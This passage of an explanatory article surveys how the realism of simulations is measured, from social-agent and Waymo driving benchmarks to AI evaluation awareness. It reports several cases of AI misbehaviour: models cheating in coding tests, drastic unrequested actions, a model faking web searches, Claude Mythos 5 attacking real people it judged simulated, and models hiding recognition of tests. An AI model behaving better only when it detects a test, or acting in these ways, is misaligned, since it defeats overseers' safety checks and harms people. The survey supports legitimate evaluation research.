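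Real people don't have a format, so this difference corresponds to nothing in human behaviour. A researcher who had tried only one version could have found that its cooperation rate matched that of human players and published the match as evidence of realism, even though another version of the same simulated person would have been far off.

In a second experiment, agents discussed politics on a simulated social network. Polarisation changed consistently when Ye and colleagues altered how strongly like-minded agents were connected, or which agents held the best-connected positions. This sensitivity is less of a fault, because the structure of real networks may well affect polarisation too. Ye and colleagues distinguish such changes to the design from changes in how the same design is presented to the model. Changes in presentation should not affect a simulation's results, but the effects of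 design changes may be what the researcher wants to study.

They recommend matching the amount of testing to the claim. A researcher looking for hypotheses needs only modest checks, while one recommending a policy needs the most extensive. But stable results aren't necessarily realistic. Agents that cooperated in every round, whatever their instructions, would pass every robustness test but would be a poor model of people.

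Simulations are most useful for "what if" experiments, but *SocioVerse2* (2026), which presents a framework for long-running social simulations, acknowledges that these are difficult to validate because the alternative never happened. The paper does compare its language-model agents with classic rule-based models. The agents reproduced the group patterns in most tasks but did worse at exact calculations, such as working out the gap to the car in front. This shows that the agents can replace the rules, but not that either kind of model behaves like people.

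Researchers can get around part of this difficulty by simulating experiments already run on real people. The results must not be in the language model's training data, so the experiment has to be unpublished or more recent than that data. A simulation that correctly predicted several such results would deserve more trust on similar, untested questions.

### The Waymo driving benchmark

Road traffic is easier to measure because movement can be recorded as numbers and large collections of recordings exist. In 2023, Montali and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving car company, created the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the first public competition for simulated road users. They define realistic agents as those that match the distribution of real driving, so the agents should show the right spread of behaviour in each situation but don't have to predict what a particular driver will do.

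The test set contains 44,920 traffic scenes. For each one, participants get a map and about one second of recorded movement, and must simulate the next eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. They simulate every car, cyclist and pedestrian present at the start, up to 128 in one scene. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, they produce 32 futures for each scene, and each future must simulate all the road users together so that the simulated drivers can react to each other.

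The rules require a closed loop, in which the agents receive the updated scene at every step. The software that controls the self-driving car must also be separate from the agents, so that a developer could later replace it with a new version. Participants run the simulations themselves and submit only the results, so Waymo relies on their written reports to check that they followed these rules.

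#### Why simpler scores fail

Collision counts alone are a poor measure of a driving simulator's realism, because a simulator in which nobody moves would score perfectly. Measuring how far each simulated car ends up from its recorded position penalises reasonable alternatives, such as overtaking a cyclist where the real driver waited.

A common compromise is to simulate several futures and score only the one closest to the recording, a measure called minADE. A simulator can do well on it with one good guess and many absurd ones. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes the winning entry of the first challenge, reports that the entry with the best minADE had a lower realism score than other entries.

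Montali and colleagues also considered comparing all simulated driving with all real driving at once, as FID does for images, but found in experiments that such comparisons weren't very sensitive. A simulator could have the right overall distribution of speeds while its cars drove fast in car parks and slowly on motorways. The challenge therefore compares each simulated scene with its own recording.

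#### The likelihood of what really happened

The score depends on how probable the recorded future was under the simulator. Suppose the simulator generates 32 futures for a scene, and we look at one car's speed three seconds in. If the real car drove at 9 metres per second and 16 of the simulated futures have it driving at between 8 and 10, the likelihood is about 16/32, or 0.5. If only four do, the likelihood is 0.125.

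A simplified example shows why a simulator has to produce varied futures. At a junction where half of the drivers turn left and half turn right, a perfect simulator sends half of its cars each way, so the recorded turn always has a likelihood of 0.5. An overconfident simulator sends 90% of its cars left, so the likelihood is 0.9 for half of the recordings and 0.1 for the other half. The plain average is 0.5 for both simulators. Montali and colleagues therefore aim to minimise the average surprise (the negative logarithm of the likelihood) of the recorded futures, which is 1 bit for the perfect simulator and 1.74 bits for the overconfident one.

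Thirty-two examples are too few to estimate the likelihood of a complete future directly, because it contains so many numbers. The challenge instead uses separate features, which *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists in three groups.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest object, time until a collision if nobody changes course |
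| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the edge of the road |

The program estimates the likelihood of the recorded value for each feature and combines the results into a weighted total between 0 and 1, called the realism meta-metric. The calculation takes a lot of computing power, and *UniMM* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulation model, uses only a subset of the scenes for its exploratory experiments.

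Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. Real drivers are partly unpredictable, so the correct distribution also gives the recorded future a likelihood below 1, as at the junction. Finding the best attainable score would require many real futures from the same starting situation, which nobody can record. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the driving is 75% realistic, and we can't tell directly how much the simulator could still improve.

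#### High scores for odd driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares programs that learned to drive in different ways. Some learned by self-play, driving among copies of themselves and improving by trial and error. Those that used no human data scored 0.68 and were particularly unlike people in speed and acceleration. Adding a little human data as a guide raised the score to 0.725. The highest score, 0.755, went to a version of SMART, a model trained on 52 days of recorded driving. But SMART collided more often and completed fewer of its drives than the programs trained by self-play with human guidance.

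The researchers developed the self-play method, so they had an interest in showing that the benchmark undervalues it. But the way the total is calculated makes such a result easy to understand. Suppose a simulated car hits something in 5% of its eight-second futures, or about once every three minutes of driving, while the recorded car doesn't. The likelihood for the collision feature is then 0.95 instead of 1. Even if collisions made up a quarter of the total, this would lower the simulator's score by only about 0.013 points, and slightly more natural acceleration could make up the difference.

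Scoring the features separately also misses how they are related. Suppose real drivers go fast when the road is clear and slowly when another car is close, and a simulator does the reverse. If the two situations are equally common, the simulated speeds and distances would each have the right distribution, so scoring them separately would not reveal the dangerous driving. Other features, such as time to collision, would probably reveal it, but no fixed list covers every combination. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse discusses these limits of the benchmark as part of the wider question of whether a single number can express how human-like a driver is.

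Developers want to know how other drivers would react to new software, but the recordings show only how those drivers reacted to what the car actually did that day. A simulator could therefore score well and still be wrong about how people respond to an unusually hesitant self-driving car. Montali and colleagues' closed-loop rule ensures that the agents can react, but the likelihood of the recorded future is little evidence of whether their reactions to unfamiliar behaviour are right.

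#### The current version

The benchmark has changed several times, and Waymo keeps separate leaderboards for earlier years. The current leaderboard uses the 2025 metrics, which added traffic light violations and changed which vehicles count towards the time-to-collision feature. Waymo's *Challenges* page says there is no formal competition in 2026, although researchers can still submit results.

Scores from different versions are not comparable. SUMO, a traffic simulator based on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, but this does not show that it is better than the 2023 winner, a learned model that scored 0.5168. SUMO's score is still a useful baseline, because a learned model that barely exceeds 0.653 on the same version has improved little on rules that need far less computing power.

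### Game players

Video game developers also need believable behaviour, for instance when a computer-controlled character replaces a missing teammate. Researchers have adapted the Turing test for this since at least 2009, when the BotPrize contest had judges assess computer-controlled players in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament*. A later competition did the same for a version of *Super Mario*.

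*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin and colleagues, 2021) concerns a more basic skill, moving through a three-dimensional game world towards a goal. Human judgement is a good standard here because the players are the audience, but a developer may produce hundreds of versions of a character during training and can't ask people to judge each one. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to tell recordings of human players from recordings of computer-controlled ones, then checked the classifiers' results against human judgements.

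The best classifiers separated people from computer-controlled players with high accuracy. Predicting people's finer judgements, such as which of two computer-controlled players seemed more human, remained an unsolved problem. The classifiers were trained only on the labels "human" and "computer", so they could rely on differences that no player would notice, as classifiers for text can. A developer could use such a classifier to confirm that a character still differs from people, but not to choose which of two characters seems more human.

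The human test is still more dependable for that choice. In *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), online workers gave hundreds of assessments of videos in which a person or a computer-controlled character moved through a game. They could not distinguish a new character, designed to move more like a person, from a real player, but they could distinguish the older characters, which served as the weak imitation that a good test needs.

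Milani and colleagues also asked the judges to explain their decisions, so that designers could learn which habits make a character look artificial. Their test covers only what a spectator can see in a video. A player in the same game could step into the character's path or lead it into a dead end, and might notice within seconds that it doesn't react as a person would.

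## Measuring how realistic a simulated test looks to an AI system

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how it behaves when it could deceive a user, break a rule or help with something harmful. They can rarely arrange such situations for real, so they simulate them, and the simulation has to look real to the model itself. A model that recognises the simulation may behave better than it would with real users, which would lead developers to underestimate the risk. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

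Many of these tests use Petri, an open-source program from the AI company Anthropic. One language model, the auditor, receives a short description of a scenario and plays it out with the model being tested, the target. The auditor writes the target's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the result of every tool the target uses, such as a file search. Researchers call the exchange an audit and its written record a transcript. An auditor that invents a company's software as it goes along leaves clues that the scenario is simulated, and a capable target can notice them.

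### Four measures of what a model notices

The simplest method is to check whether the target writes that it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can search that reasoning for such remarks. This method misses any recognition that the target doesn't put into words. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 through a group of tests in which a model can cheat, and its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 1.2% of them. When they showed the transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test, it answered yes every time.

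Counts of how often a model says it recognizes a test also depend on how much of its reasoning the developer reveals. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's. They sometimes had neither for GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a low count for those models may only mean that there was little to read.

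Another approach is to use a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a neural network calculates while it processes a text. A probe can detect that the model recognizes a test even if the model never writes this down. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers usually don't have for commercial models. Researchers also have to train the probe on examples of tests and real conversations, and it may learn to detect something that often accompanies tests, such as exam-like wording, instead of the model's recognition.

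Anthropic has used such internal readouts in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internals reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the model's recognition that it is being tested to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The 43% could include cases where the model became more careful and cases where it took a risk because it thought nothing was real.

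Researchers can also show a model a finished transcript and ask it to rate the realism from 0 to 10, but nobody knows how well calibrated these ratings are. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that the ratings clustered around a few values, mostly at the confident ends of the scale. Some real coding sessions were confidently rated as tests.

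Kissane and colleagues prefer a fourth measure, the realism win rate. They show a judge model one simulated and one real transcript and ask which is real. They repeat this with many real transcripts and count how often the judge picks the simulated one. If the judge picks a simulated session over 8 of 25 real ones, the session's win rate is 32%. The ideal is 50%, as in any paired test.

The win rate measures what a model can detect when asked to look, but a target in the middle of a task hasn't been asked. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat stated recognition as a lower limit on evaluation awareness and the win rate as closer to an upper limit. The win rate also depends on which real transcripts the researchers choose. Of the four measures, only Anthropic's readouts show, and only partly, whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

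### Supplying real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues wrote five coding scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, and ran Petri ten times on each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played both the auditor and the target. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning on, compared the 50 audits with 25 randomly selected sessions from Kissane's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It judged the simulated session more realistic in 4.6% of the comparisons.

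The researchers then gave the auditor a folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and advice on using them. The auditor could search the folder and copy or adapt what it found. The win rate rose to 32.8%. Providing only the prompts and tools also produced a substantial improvement. So did providing codebases that were less relevant to the scenario, although the auditor ignored the folder more often and went back to inventing code. Stated recognition and single ratings improved as well.

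Yet the more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in them, but the margin of error was large. Recognising a test may have little effect on this kind of cheating. Alternatively, Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain of its situation, and audits with a win rate of 32.8% would not make it that certain.

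Routine coding sessions from one person also make the judge's task easy, because it can pick the more dramatic transcript as the test. The researchers therefore built a second set of 30 real transcripts, with ten Claude Code sessions, ten WildChat conversations that contained harmful requests, and ten WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

They used this set for a higher-stakes scenario, in which the target, Claude Sonnet 4, learns that it is about to be shut down. Even with the folder of real material, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the scenario description to be more detailed and realistic raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the folder as well raised it only to 19.3%.

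Kissane and colleagues also had the same judge, Sonnet 4.5, compare real transcripts with each other. It took the harmful WildChat conversations for tests most often, the Claude Code sessions least often, and the conversations with vulnerable users at a rate in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. In a separate check, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 replied to the opening messages of real harmful conversations, and in about 1% of their replies they reasoned that they might be in a test.

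The win rate of real transcripts of the same kind is a better target for a simulated test than 50%, provided that the developer can find enough of them. For example, if real harmful requests win only 30% of their comparisons with other real transcripts, a perfect simulation of a harmful request would also win about 30%. A developer who kept revising it until it reached 50% would end up with something milder than real misuse.

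### The order of the transcripts

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Menon examined whether the judge's choice depends on which transcript comes first. The test used ten simulated audits, five for each of two high-stakes scenarios, and ten real technical conversations from WildChat. Each judge saw every pair three times in each order, for 300 comparisons per scenario. The judges also rated each transcript on its own from 0 to 10.

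| Judge | Advantage of second place | Win rate, averaged over both orders | Win rate predicted from single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 to 43 points | 28% to 45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 to 9 points | 4.4% to 7% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.5 could see the same transcript as a carefully constructed test when it came first and as genuine work when it came second. The prediction from the single ratings is 0% because no simulated transcript had a higher average rating than any real one.

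Menon recommends showing every pair in both orders and reporting the win rate alongside other measures. Both are sensible, but averaging over the two orders doesn't necessarily remove the error. A judge that ignored the texts and always picked the second transcript would average 50% over both orders, the same score a perfect simulation would get. If Sonnet 4.5 behaved like this in a share of its comparisons equal to its bias, between 15 and 22 points of its average win rate would not reflect realism. For Opus 4.5 it would be about 4 points, which is most of its win rate.

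That estimate assumes the judge could have recognised the simulated transcript in those pairs if the order had not distracted it. If the judge was instead unsure and picked by order, random guessing would have produced the same average, and the balanced win rate would be sound. The single ratings support the first explanation, since the same judges separated the two groups completely when they saw one transcript at a time. Researchers can also measure the bias directly by pairing real transcripts with each other and counting how often the judge picks the second, as Kissane and colleagues did.

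Menon acknowledges that it is an open question whether single ratings or side-by-side comparisons better represent a target's situation. Single ratings come closer in one respect, because a target has no real transcript to compare against. But a target sees the scenario one message at a time while working on something else, and nobody has asked it to be suspicious.

The experiment was small and used judges from only one company. Its simulated audits were coding sessions with tools, whereas the real transcripts were chats, so the judges may have recognised the format. Menon also generated audits with Kissane and colleagues' method, and Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar preference for the transcript shown second. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 never picked one of these audits as real, even when it was shown second. The 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues report therefore depends partly on the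 choice of Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and a stronger judge might have found the same audits much less convincing.

### Plausible scenarios and faithful simulations

A model can recognize a test because the situation is unlikely or because the simulation is poor. If a model in an exact replica of a company's network finds evidence of a crime in the first file it opens, the simulation is faithful but the event is implausible. A request to fix a small bug is plausible, but the simulation is poor if the files contradict each other. Ahlqvist and colleagues take this distinction between task realism and environment realism from earlier work at the UK AI Security Institute.

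A suspicious situation and artificial prompts and tools need different remedies. Using real prompts and tools did little to make Kissane and colleagues' shutdown scenario look more realistic, because the situation itself was suspicious. It consistently helped in three ordinary programming tasks, where the situation would not arouse suspicion.

Ahlqvist and colleagues isolated the second fault by starting audits with the first user message of 50 real Claude Code sessions. The judge compared each audit with the original session. Because both transcripts had the same task, only the simulation could reveal which was which. With the best single method, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was still below 20%, so even a task copied word for word from a real user is not enough to make an audit look real to the judge.

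The reverse limit is harder to overcome. Developers most want to test rare and serious situations, and a real one would look suspicious too.

### Better actions and a real coding program

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried two ways of making audits more convincing. They call the first critique refinement, and it applies to every action that the auditor takes:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user's message or the result of a tool.
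2. A copy of the target reads the draft in context and explains what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft. A copy of the target compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.
4. Four drafts go through two rounds of this in parallel, and a knockout tournament picks the one with which the audit continues.

The second method, called DISH, runs the target inside a real coding assistant, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The target therefore sees the same system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders as in normal use, and the auditor doesn't have to invent them. The researchers tested critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, half of which were rewordings of the other half. In both tests, the judge was another copy of the target. The table gives the realism win rates.

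| Target | Varied scenarios: Petri alone | Varied scenarios: critique refinement | Coding scenarios: Petri alone | Coding scenarios: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped every model, whereas the gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the methods gave the highest win rate in coding scenarios for every target, though the rate for GPT-5.5 was only 9%. DISH left stated recognition roughly unchanged, but adding critique refinement reduced it. For Claude Opus 4.7, the average score fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These targets could still pick out most of the audits when asked, so a developer who looked only at stated recognition might wrongly think that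 the combined method had nearly solved the problem.

The rows of the table aren't comparable because each target judges its own audits. Opus 4.8 may have a lower win rate than Sonnet 4.6 because it is better at spotting the same faults. With weaker models, the win rate can be too high. In a longer version of critique refinement that selected actions differently, Haiku 4.5 picked the simulated transcript 83% of the time, up from 66% with Petri alone. Both figures are above 50%, so Haiku usually mistook the audits for the real conversations, much as people do with some generated faces. The increase doesn't show that the method improved the audits.

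The easiest way to make a test look like ordinary use is to remove what it was meant to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had another model score how closely each audit followed its scenario, from 0 to 1, and critique refinement lowered the score for all four targets. The fall was largest for GPT-5.5, from 0.88 to 0.73. When GPT-5.5 criticised a draft, it considered the scenario's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. But realism still improved in scenarios where the audit mostly kept to its purpose.

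Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested using the extra computing power for longer audits, letting the auditor take 235 turns and try several approaches. The most realistic attempt with Sonnet 4.6 had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios. However, the longer audits provoked more misbehaviour, so they are the better choice for finding as many faults as possible, provided that the target doesn't adjust its behaviour to tests.

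Making the audits more realistic also changed what they found. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The refined audits introduced harmful requests more gradually, inside routine work. Sonnet 4.6 often went along with these requests, although it refused when an ordinary audit made the harm obvious. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour had been drastic action that nobody requested, and the refined audits no longer created the crises that led to it. Because the situations had changed too, these results don't show that the models behaved differently because they no longer recognised a test.

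Critique refinement also lets the model under test help design the test. To pass, it could give advice that made the audits harmless or easy to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning but did not investigate it further.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can build a test from a real conversation instead of imitating one. LURE, which Ivanov and Africa published in 2026, replays a record of real work by an AI agent and adds the test question at the end. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, these tests are nearly as realistic as genuine conversations.

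OpenAI's version, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, adds nothing to the real conversations it uses. The researchers take a recent conversation between a user and an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They then search the replies for misbehaviour and use its frequency to predict how often it will occur after release.

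To find out whether a model can recognise a simulated test, researchers replayed GPT-5.2's conversations and compared the replays with real use and with conventional tests. The table shows the share of transcripts that a copy of GPT-5.2 called a test when asked, the share in which the model's reasoning showed that it suspected its good behaviour was being tested, and the share in which it reasoned about how someone would check or grade it.

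| Source of the transcripts | Called a test when asked | Suspicion in the reasoning | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests in which a model can cheat | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

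By all three measures, the replayed conversations were far closer to real use than the conventional tests. The 5% of real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. When the model correctly identified conventional tests, it usually seemed to rely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

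Replay also predicted behaviour fairly well. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new release, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Overall, though, replay was only about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the many rates that were similar for both models and to a fixed bias in their method, which mainly distorts predictions for rates that changed little. The largest error concerned a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live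 product, so these errors also came from unfaithful simulation.

Replay is hardest when the model acts on the world. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and researchers can't let an unreleased model run them on live systems. In replays of conversations between OpenAI's employees and its coding agent, Williams and colleagues had another model invent the results of the commands. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the simulated continuation with the real one and at first picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services.

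That is almost exactly the ideal, but the judge had a harder task than in the Petri studies because both transcripts shared the same real beginning and only the last part could reveal the simulation. The researchers had also repeatedly adjusted the simulator's instructions against this kind of judge, though they strengthened the judge as well. A judge not used in those adjustments might still find differences.

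Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five OpenAI models. For the three newest models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool-using agents than for other kinds, because WildChat contains little work by such agents.

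Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved in the replayed conversations. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Petri's scenarios are entirely simulated, so the agreement may mean that tests can rank models correctly even when they are recognisable as tests. The researchers also suggest a less reassuring explanation, that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts, rather than the rare and serious behaviour that Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke.

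Replay can't easily measure that rare behaviour either. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. New abilities may also lead users into situations that no earlier conversation contains.

### Suspicion in the newest models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

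A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and a model that considers this in nearly every test might also consider it in many real conversations. To interpret the 96%, we would need the same measurement for Mythos 5.2 in real use, which Williams and colleagues provided for GPT-5.2. The 43% that cheema discusses is lower partly because it counts only transcripts in which recognizing the test shaped a choice, though the two figures come from different tests.

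A model's own statements are becoming a less dependable sign of whether it has recognized a test. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though not over tens of thousands of words. A future model may therefore notice a test without ever mentioning it.

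Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. By that standard, a test can still reveal a fault when the model recognises it as a test, but good behaviour in such a test remains weak evidence of safety.

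### Would the same transcripts convince people?

The studies of the win rate used models as judges. Ahlqvist and colleagues had people annotate 65 transcripts to check how well their judges detected stated recognition, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated the judgements behind the win rate.

Earlier comparisons suggest that either people or models may be better at detecting machine-generated content, depending on the material. In *SWE-Together*, four annotators couldn't tell coding sessions with a simulated user from sessions with a real one, whereas GPT-5.5 almost never mistook one of Petri's coding audits for a real session. The sessions came from different simulators, so this isn't a direct comparison. GPT-5 identified the machine's contribution to short written answers more reliably than people did. Nine models did worse than people on spoken dialogues, so a listener could easily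 detect a simulated recording that a model had judged real.

People and models also become suspicious for different reasons. A model can check every file name in a 60-turn transcript against every other, which few readers would have the patience to do. An experienced programmer might notice a request phrased in a way no colleague would use. Sonnet 4.5 distrusts harmful requests, but a person who moderates online conversations for a living would know how common such requests are.

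When the purpose is to prevent a model from recognising a test, human judgements of realism cannot replace that model's own. Human readers can still help explain a low win rate. If programmers who use coding assistants every day judged the same pairs in both orders, a developer could separate the faults that anyone would notice from those that only a model detects. The developer could correct the first kind by hand, but might need a method such as critique refinement to find the second.
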